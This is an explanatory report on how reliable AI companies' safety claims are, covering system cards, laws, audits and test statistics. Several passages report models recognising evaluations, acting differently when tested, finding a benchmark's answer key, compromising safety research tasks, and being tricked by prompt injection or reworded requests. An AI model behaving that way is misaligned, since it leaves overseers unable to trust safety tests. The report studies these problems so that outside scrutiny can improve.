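# How reliable are AI companies' claims that their safety and transparency practices work?

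## What AI companies claim about safety, and where the claims appear

A safety claim is a public statement by an AI company that a model, safeguard, process or disclosure achieves a stated safety result. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, blocking those requests with filters, or banning abusive accounts. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta make these claims when they release a model or revise their safety policies, and since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish some of this material. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work behind a claim, so they have to judge it from what the company publishes and whatever else they can find out.

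### Five kinds of claim

Many claims describe how a model behaves. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on its own automated behavioral audit. "Aligned" roughly means that the model acts as its makers and users intend. Claims about behaviour can also go beyond what was tested. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5 and inferred a similar level for Fable 5 because the two share one underlying model.

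Some safety claims are about the safeguards a company puts around a model. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that Fable has additional safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used for defence and attack. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards, so testing the model without safeguards could not show whether the claim about Fable is true.

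Companies also claim to have followed a process. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Such a claim can be true even if nobody is safer, because finishing a report on safeguards doesn't by itself improve them.

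Claims about overall risk are more ambitious because they rest on claims of the other kinds. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four companies and traces Meta's argument for releasing its model Muse Spark. Meta's tests before safeguards indicated that the model's chemistry and biology abilities were probably in a high-risk category. Meta then concluded that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level for use in its assistant, Meta AI. That conclusion depends on the safeguards working as well as Meta believes.

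A model that behaves well can still pose a high risk. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that the model is its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, but that it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company has released. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

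Finally, companies claim that their disclosures inform people. When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its safety policy in February, it promised new measures to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". A better test of that than the number of pages published would be whether readers can now learn something relevant to their decisions that they could not learn before.

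### The documents

Companies make some of these claims in interviews and launch announcements, but any evidence for them usually appears in one of four types of document, all written by the company's own staff.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. According to Samadi, these cards began as short fact sheets about a trained model; Anthropic's 2025 card for its Claude 4 models runs to 124 pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covered cybersecurity skills, alignment and the model's welfare, along with the tests tied to the company's safety policy. It also summarised findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, and Anthropic later had to correct the summary to match the latest version of the group's report. The company may therefore write the account that most people read,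 even when outsiders do the testing.

Google split its case for Gemini 3 Pro across three documents. In the short model card, it said the model had reached none of its Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds Google sets for dangerous abilities. A separate report contains the definitions of those levels and Google's basis for deciding that the model fell below them, and some details of method are in a supplement. Samadi does not object to the split itself, but sees a weakness when the card circulates without the other documents.

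A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has chapters on the company's roadmap, its risk reports, outside review of those reports, and governance. Much of a framework consists of promises, which become claims about the past only when the company later says it kept them.

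A risk report is a company's written argument that its models pose a stated level of risk. Anthropic published the first one under the current version of its policy in February 2026. A risk report weighs what the company's AI systems can do against the measures in place to contain them. It covers those systems together, while a system card accompanies a particular release.

California law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model in the most powerful class. A company can use its system card to meet this requirement, so the two are often the same document.

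### Three questions to ask of a claim

A claim is checkable if the company stated it precisely enough, and outsiders have enough access, for an outsider to find it wrong. It is supported if the published evidence is good enough to justify it. Under a usable test of support that Samadi proposes, a reader should be able to follow the steps from a measured behaviour to the safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. A separate question is whether events confirmed the claim.

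Almost any combination of answers to these questions is possible, though people tend to treat them as one question. The first two claims in the table are Anthropic's, from 2026, and the other two are invented.

| Claim | Checkable? | Supported? | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development is very low | In part, and better with non-public material | No, in METR's judgement | Not settled |
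| The company has completed an internal report on data retention and safeguards | Not from outside, since the report is internal | Only by the company's word | Unknown outside the company |
| The model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests | Yes | Yes, by a large and well-designed test | No: a month later users find a wording that defeats it |
| Our filter runs on every conversation | Yes, by someone with the logs | No, the company published nothing | Yes: the logs later confirm it |

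METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). This does not mean the conclusion is false. This report calls a claim unfounded if it was false or lacked adequate evidence when the company made it. The refusal claim in the table would be unfounded as a promise about every future wording, because the test could not have shown that, but not if it only described the test result.

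Claims about overall risk are the hardest to check against events. Even if the chance of a catastrophe in a given year were as high as ten percent, nine such years in ten would pass without one, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a company's estimate was right. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This revision doesn't settle whether the February estimate was too optimistic, because the risk may have grown in the meantime.

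### Who relies on the claims, and what the law requires

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether the safeguards companies promise exist. These groups bear the consequences if a claim is wrong, but they have little means of checking it. A hospital that buys an AI tool, for instance, is exposed to any errors in the developer's testing.

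California and the European Union both require part of this reporting by law, though for different readers. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature says it acted because not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

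SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

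The act also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

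The ban is narrow because "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A false statement about how well a chatbot treats distressed teenagers would ordinarily fall outside the ban. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on safety frameworks and transparency, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

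The EU's main instrument is the AI Act. To help companies comply with it, independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

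That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must write a safety framework and, for each such model, a Model Report, and give both to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. In the Model Report, a company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and may redact only what national security law requires.

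The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code's separate transparency chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), merely encourages companies to consider publishing the technical documentation they prepare for the AI Office and for firms that build on their models.

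The EU's penalty for misstatement is in the AI Act rather than the Code. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in answer to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission's powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026 and include getting access to a model to evaluate it. This provision covers only answers to the regulator. California's ban also covers statements to customers and the press, but only on a narrow subject.

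### Why a company's own account is both valuable and suspect

AI companies know their systems best because they hold the training records and usage logs and can test versions that customers never see. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, one without the usual training to refuse, to find out whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. It found that the model fell well short of that. Outsiders who test the public product learn little about this ability because they run into refusals.

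Companies also publish information that embarrasses them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, using figures from Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report, that the filters were off for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind after reading this one, because the company had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. Such an admission deserves more credence than a favourable result, since the company gains nothing obvious by inventing it. But Mowshowitz made his verdict conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, which even a candid report cannot establish.

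There is reason to be suspicious of companies' safety claims even if nobody is lying. A company chooses which tests to run and when to stop, its staff write up the results, and it earns money sooner if the model looks safe enough to sell. The results can therefore be slanted in the company's favour without any sentence being false. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but added that they still largely rely on self-reporting. A legal ban on misleading statements helps only partly, because a company can also reduce its legal risk by saying less.

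Brundage and colleagues more bluntly describe companies as "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. They do not think publishing more would solve the problem, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They add that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough information for a reader to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

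## Restating a claim so that it can be checked

Many safety claims are too vague to prove wrong. "Our model is safe for teenagers" could refer to many different tests, or none, and a reader looking for evidence will usually find something that seems to fit. It helps to first rewrite the claim so that a test could contradict it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim.

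### PICO, and what AI adds to it

Medical researchers have a standard way of making a claim specific, known as PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcome). In this form, the claim that a drug prevents strokes might become "Among people over 65 with an irregular heartbeat (population), does this drug (intervention) prevent more strokes within two years (outcome) than warfarin, an older treatment (comparator)?" The bodies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug also start from a question of this form.

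The same elements fit a claim about AI. The population is the users or requests the claim covers. The intervention is the model, safeguard or process meant to make things safer, and the comparator is whatever the company measures it against, such as the previous version or no safeguard. The outcome is the behaviour or harm the company counts.

An AI product can change within days, so a restated claim also needs the model version, the date and the test conditions. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, it revised the card because it had replaced a Fable safeguard concerning the development of advanced language models. The new safeguard passed flagged requests to an older Opus model. A claim about "Fable 5" could therefore describe slightly different products on 9 June and 11 June.

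A product's name may not tell a tester which model replied. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable's safeguards flagged a request in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The tool recorded the switch in a log entry separate from the answer. Testers who sent flagged requests through Anthropic's API got a refusal. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored the product as customers would use it, including refusals and substitutions. Both approaches are reasonable, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the tester chose.

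Test conditions can change what a score means. If the tester marks refusals as wrong answers, a model that refuses dangerous questions can score poorly even if it could have answered them correctly. SecureBio, which tests AI models' knowledge of biology, had this problem when it compared an unreleased model with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. Those two models refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in some of its tests, but they outscored the unreleased model on the questions they did answer.

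Companies also run different tests under different conditions. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model thinks least before answering, because most use happens there. It runs capability tests at the highest setting to find the limit of what the model can do. This division is sensible, but it means a good safety score is little evidence of how the model behaves at the highest setting, where it is most capable.

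### A worked example

Suppose a company announces, "Our filter blocks 99% of harmful requests." The sentence and all the figures in this example are invented. The claim omits nearly everything a reader would need to check it, although the number makes it sound precise.

| Element | What the sentence leaves open |
|---|---|
| Population | Whose requests? Did they come from real customers, or did the company write them? In which languages, and about which dangers? |
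| Intervention | Which filter, attached to which model? |
| Comparator | Compared with no filter, last year's filter or a competitor's? |
| Outcome | Harmful by whose judgement? Does half an answer count as a block? How many harmless requests does the filter block as well? |
| Version and date | Does the result apply to the product on sale today? |
| Test conditions | How determined was the user? Did testers ask once, or spend a week rewording the request? |

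A restated version might read as follows.

> We tested version 3 of our filter between 1 and 14 March 2026 on the model we sell to businesses. Biologists from outside the company wrote 1,000 requests for help with making a biological weapon, and a second group of biologists agreed that a full answer to any of them would be dangerous. The testers sent each request once, in plain English. The filter blocked 990 of them completely. With the filter off, the model refused 900 of the same requests. The filter also blocked 15 of 1,000 ordinary biology questions.

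An outsider with access to the product and a similar set of requests could now show that the claim is wrong, if it is. The claim is also less impressive than before, because the model alone already refused 900 of the requests and the filter mattered only for the other 100. The filter stopped at least 90 of those, which is still a large improvement, but a reader of the original sentence might have credited it with all 990. The claim should include the figure for ordinary questions because a filter that blocked everything would stop every harmful request and still be useless.

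The restated claim doesn't cover hacking, requests in Arabic, or people who keep trying. Persistent users require a separate claim, such as "five experienced testers spent 40 hours each trying to get past the filter, and two succeeded". Both claims could be true of the same filter, but a buyer worried about skilled attackers would care much more about the second. The harm from the remaining 1 percent also depends on how many people try.

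Some of these details will be missing from a real claim. The reader should write "not stated" for each one rather than guess, because the natural guess usually favors the company. The missing details can then be used as a list of questions for the company.

Companies can supply this kind of detail. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI published safety scores by category alongside those of three earlier Instant models, and marked each statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant, the model it was replacing. The score for gore fell significantly from 0.867 to 0.703, and the score for sexual content from 0.857 to 0.806, where 1 is perfect. A reader of the table could see that "as safe as its predecessor" was wrong for those two categories. OpenAI also disclosed that it had merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests and renamed "violence" as "gore", which readers need to know when comparing the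 figures with an older system card.

### How many published claims pass

Two audits presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, tried to count how many claims meet this kind of standard. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It used a six-field rubric to judge whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21 percent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and a lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation. A company could fix the wording quickly, but outsiders would still need access to the test to check the claim.

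Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and it is too small to give a precise estimate. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13 to 33 percent. A stricter or looser rubric would also change the share.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that tests models made by others. The paper rated 38.1 percent of the claims well supported, 20.1 percent unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3 percent well supported and 28.1 percent unsubstantiated.

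That mix of documents limits what we can conclude from the result about the largest companies. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so small developers may account for much of the sample, and the HELM reports are not developers' accounts of their own work. Mahule gives a statistical range of 33.5 to 42.8 percent around the overall figure, but that range accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for whether another person reading the same cards would have judged the same claims "well supported".

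The 21 percent and the 26.3 percent shouldn't be compared or averaged, because Chaudhury measured something close to whether a claim is checkable, while Mahule's scale is closer to whether it is supported, and a claim can be one without the other. A more useful comparison is within Mahule's audit, where safety claims did worse than claims in general on the same scale.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found a similar problem with individual test scores. It assembled more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside organisation had reported the same result, outsiders had filled in 16.6 percent of these settings and developers none. Most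 of the tests were not about safety, and the data come from shared repositories, so some settings may be in company PDFs but not have been copied across. The omissions matter because, when more than one organisation had reported a score, the results differed by more than the survey's 5 percent threshold in about half of the cases.

### Three model reports against a checklist

An average over many claims doesn't show what is missing from any particular one. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed standard for reporting tests of whether a model knows enough chemistry or biology to help someone make a weapon. Its 28 criteria cover what danger a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, which version of the model they used and how they got the best performance out of it, how the model scored, how people score on the same test, and how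 the company interpreted the result. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The information has to be in the model report itself, so that readers don't have to search other papers for it.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could score well by fully describing a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

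Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. They found that OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 reached 11 of 23 at best, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 5 of 19. The three companies had different gaps, so a report that combined their best practices would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria.

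Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models (the comparator, in PICO terms), which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. On one test the experts had faced a harder format, so that comparison favors the model.

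OpenAI's report on o3 shows how much the format of a test can matter. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, so o3 appeared to be no better than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where a model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But readers of the o3 report could not have known that the easier format might have hidden a difference between the models.

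All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included a sample question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or specified what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Without that last item, a reader can't tell whether the company would have accepted unfavorable results from its own tests.

All three scorers had helped write the standard, which might have made them strict about its finer points. They partly guarded against this by having two people score most tests separately and inviting the companies to dispute the results. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of their time, so most other companies would probably have scored worse.

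The scores describe 2025, before companies had seen the checklist, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed over time. For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on how well they assess risk, which includes the quality of their testing as well as what they disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+, and the other five got a D- or an F. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its panel graded against an absolute standard.

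A report can also earn a good broad grade while leaving out important details. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) described the chemistry and biology section of the Claude 4 report as having a "High level of detail", but no test in that report met even half of the STREAM criteria. Both verdicts are fair, because Anthropic wrote about 15 pages on the subject and reported more than ten evaluations but didn't include enough detail for a reader to check a particular result.

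### Restating a claim from an Anthropic system card

Anthropic's full claim was that the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". This is better than most claims. The intervention is Mythos 5, the comparator is Opus 4.8, and the outcome includes deception and cooperating with users' attempts at misuse. The population is the situations tested in Anthropic's own automated assessment, which may not resemble how customers use the model. "Low" can't be checked until someone specifies what level would count as high.

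Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* shows why the outcome needs particular care. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, studied the document without testing the models. It highlighted a test by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the card, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula complains that Anthropic reported these declines quietly under a reassuring headline. Both the headline and the test result may be accurate, because the overall level of misbehaviour can stay the same while one serious kind becomes more common. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

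The analysis also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or unpublished evaluation methods. Others required very large amounts of computing, or settings that customers could not select. Testers without special access could not examine Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

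None of this shows that the results are wrong. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contamination. Simula also criticised a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without any notice to users. This appears to be the safeguard that Anthropic replaced two days after it published the card.

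### What secrecy can explain

Companies have a good reason to withhold some of what is missing. A detailed account of how a model performed on weapons questions could help someone build a weapon, or show them which tricks work on the model. In a passage that McCaslin and colleagues quote, Anthropic promises to release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don’t Trust the Process* that limits on outside access are also commonly justified by citing trade secrets and privacy.

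The need for secrecy explains why a company would not publish its full set of test questions, the names of pathogens, or the exact prompts that produced a model's best results. Publishing the questions could also ruin the test, because later models might learn the answers in training. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for publishing no sample question at all, since one question gives away little. OpenAI printed examples with the dangerous parts removed in a 2024 study of biological threats. The Claude Opus 4 report included no sample from a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

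Because sensitive details can be hazardous to publish, STREAM lets a company leave them out without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. The public then has to trust the independent body, but no longer has to rely on the company's word alone.

Security doesn't justify many of the omissions, because attackers gain nothing from learning how many questions a test contained, how uncertain the score is, or whether two graders agreed. Some of the missing information was already public. Other researchers, for example, had published papers containing the human scores that Google left out. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that SecureBio tested a candidate for the launch version and that OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for the testing. If an outside tester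 can safely publish those details about one of the most capable models in biology, the company that built the model can safely publish them as well.

Other explanations are more ordinary. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules, and Reed and colleagues suggest that the writers may not have thought of some items. Reed and colleagues accept that it is difficult for a company to specify in advance what would change its mind when staff weigh many pieces of evidence together. They still recommend publishing a provisional list, which the company could revise as it learned more.

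The company with the 99 percent filter would be right to withhold the wording that got past it. It could still disclose who judged the requests harmful, how long the testers tried to get past the filter, and how many of them succeeded.

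## Deciding what would count as evidence that a practice works

After restating a claim precisely, readers need to decide what evidence would justify it, preferably before seeing what the company has published. A company that says its filter protects the public might cite a written policy, a test score or a fall in abuse, and each supports a different conclusion.

### From a written policy to a proven effect

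The table lists five kinds of evidence that a safety practice works, from weakest to strongest. Medicine has a more elaborate system, called GRADE, for rating how much to trust a body of evidence.

| Evidence | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | The company has said what it intends to do | Staff may not follow the policy |
| The company carried out the policy | Staff did the work | The work may have no effect |
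| Test results improved | The practice works under the conditions of the test | Real users, or the model itself, may behave differently outside the test |
| Harm or misuse fell in real use | Things got better after the company introduced the practice | Something else may have caused the improvement |
| Harm or misuse fell by more than it would have done anyway | The practice caused at least part of the improvement | The effect may fade, or may not carry over to the next model |

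Weaker kinds of evidence are still needed when stronger evidence exists. A filter that does very well in tests protects nobody if staff never switch it on. Anthropic's biological filters, for example, were off for eleven months on its contractors' chats.

Companies often word a claim as if they had better evidence than they have published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly survey of what AI developers disclose, quotes Google's account of how it releases a model. Google starts with internal testing, then moves on to trusted outsiders and then to a small share of users, "constantly testing to ensure mitigations are working as intended before we expand". By itself, this statement is evidence only that Google has a policy of testing, though a reader could easily take it to mean that tests have shown Google's safeguards to work. Google's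 tests may be excellent, but it was not among the three companies, out of 13, that had published an evaluation of how well their safeguards worked.

The same survey found that eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of whether the safeguards worked, and no company published enough for an outsider to repeat such an evaluation.

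Figures from real use can also prove less than they seem to. Suppose a company announces that it banned 10,000 accounts for seeking help with cyberattacks. This shows that it enforces its rules, but if the number is higher than before, the cause could be better detection or more attempted attacks. To find out how much abuse the company missed, someone would have to check a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

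Even a genuine fall in abuse might have another cause, such as the worst abusers moving to a rival's product. A company could check this by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and comparing the two halves. That might be reasonable for a change in how a chatbot handles insults, but no company should leave half its users without a bioweapons filter. Bioweapons attacks are also so rare that the company would probably learn nothing from the comparison. For the worst harms, tests are often the best evidence anyone can get, so their quality matters a great deal.

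### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose testers send a filter 300 dangerous requests and it blocks all of them. The filter might be perfect, but it might also fail about once in every hundred requests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1 percent and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A filter with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to block all 300, so the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent.

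In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) To show that a filter fails less than once in 10,000 requests, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The rule doesn't apply to the filter in the invented 99 percent claim, because it missed 10 of 1,000 requests. Its true miss rate on such requests could be as high as about 1.7 percent.

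The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 30 requests and send each in ten different wordings, they have sent 300 messages, but a filter that blocks one wording will probably block the other nine. In the worst case, the test amounts to only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10 percent.

Whether a 1 percent failure rate is acceptable depends partly on the number of messages. If a service handles a billion messages and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that misses 1 percent of the 100,000 harmful messages lets 1,000 through. Making the filter stricter also tends to block more harmless messages. If it blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless messages, it will block about a million of them, roughly ten for every harmful message it stops.

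These limits do not apply to a determined attacker, because the calculation assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the test. When a company writes its own test requests, an attacker looks for a wording its staff did not think of, and can reuse and share it once it works. That wording might get past the filter almost every time, even though the filter blocked all 300 of the company's requests.

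Persistence helps even an unskilled attacker. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and may need far fewer attempts. But a company can limit attempts by banning accounts after a few suspicious requests, so a test of resistance to attackers should include the bans as well as the filter.

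### When the test measures the wrong thing

More trials reduce the role of chance, but they do not help if the test is a poor guide to the harm. Many tests of biological risk measure how well a model answers factual questions, because this is much cheaper and safer than watching people try to make a weapon. Medical researchers call an easily measured stand-in like this a surrogate measure. It can overstate or understate the risk. A model that beats experts on written virology questions might be little use to a novice in a laboratory, and one with a mediocre score might be good at working out why an experiment failed.

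A company that relies on such a test should therefore state why it expects the score to track the harm. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) looked for assumptions like this in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Eight reports stated none, and no report covered them comprehensively. The eight included some by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, so outside testers leave them out too.

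A test can also underestimate a model if the testers fail to draw out its full ability, for example by withholding a tool that ordinary users would have or marking a correct answer wrong because of its format. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman collected several examples in AI Lab Watch's 2025 critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman adds that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct, but Meta might have cleared a dangerous model using the same test.

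Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is more realistic if a user can easily pick out the best of several answers, but the lower one may be more realistic if the model has to act alone and a mistake would end the task.

Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of research engineering tasks when Anthropic tested it, but METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, though Stein-Perlman thinks it should have explained why. With a gap that large, it is hard to learn much from the 0.24 Anthropic reported for the next model, Sonnet 3.7. Stein-Perlman picked these cases because they were bad, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is.

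Staff surveys, such as the one METR criticised in Anthropic's case about automated research, are weaker evidence of a model's abilities than a good test. Employees may know the model better than anyone, but their answers are estimates, and they may know which answers would delay a release.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test much as it would with customers. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, and that companies could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking a test called BrowseComp and then found the answer key.

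Companies have begun to report how often their models suspect they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model voiced this suspicion in about 9 percent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The true figure could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Models' ability to recognise tests can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to act covertly against their users' wishes. Covert behaviour became rarer in tests, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test, and might not carry over to real use. *The Evaluation Differential* argues that once there is evidence that models behave differently in tests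 and in real use, a company should narrow its claim, whatever the cause. OpenAI could still say that covert behaviour fell in its tests, but this evidence alone would not justify saying that it fell by as much among customers.

It is less clear how much models' recognition of tests distorts results. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, either in a single exchange or while they controlled a simulated robot step by step. In episodes where the model's reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19 percent of the single exchanges and 6 percent of the robot tasks. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 percent when it did not. The other two models with downloadable weights also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

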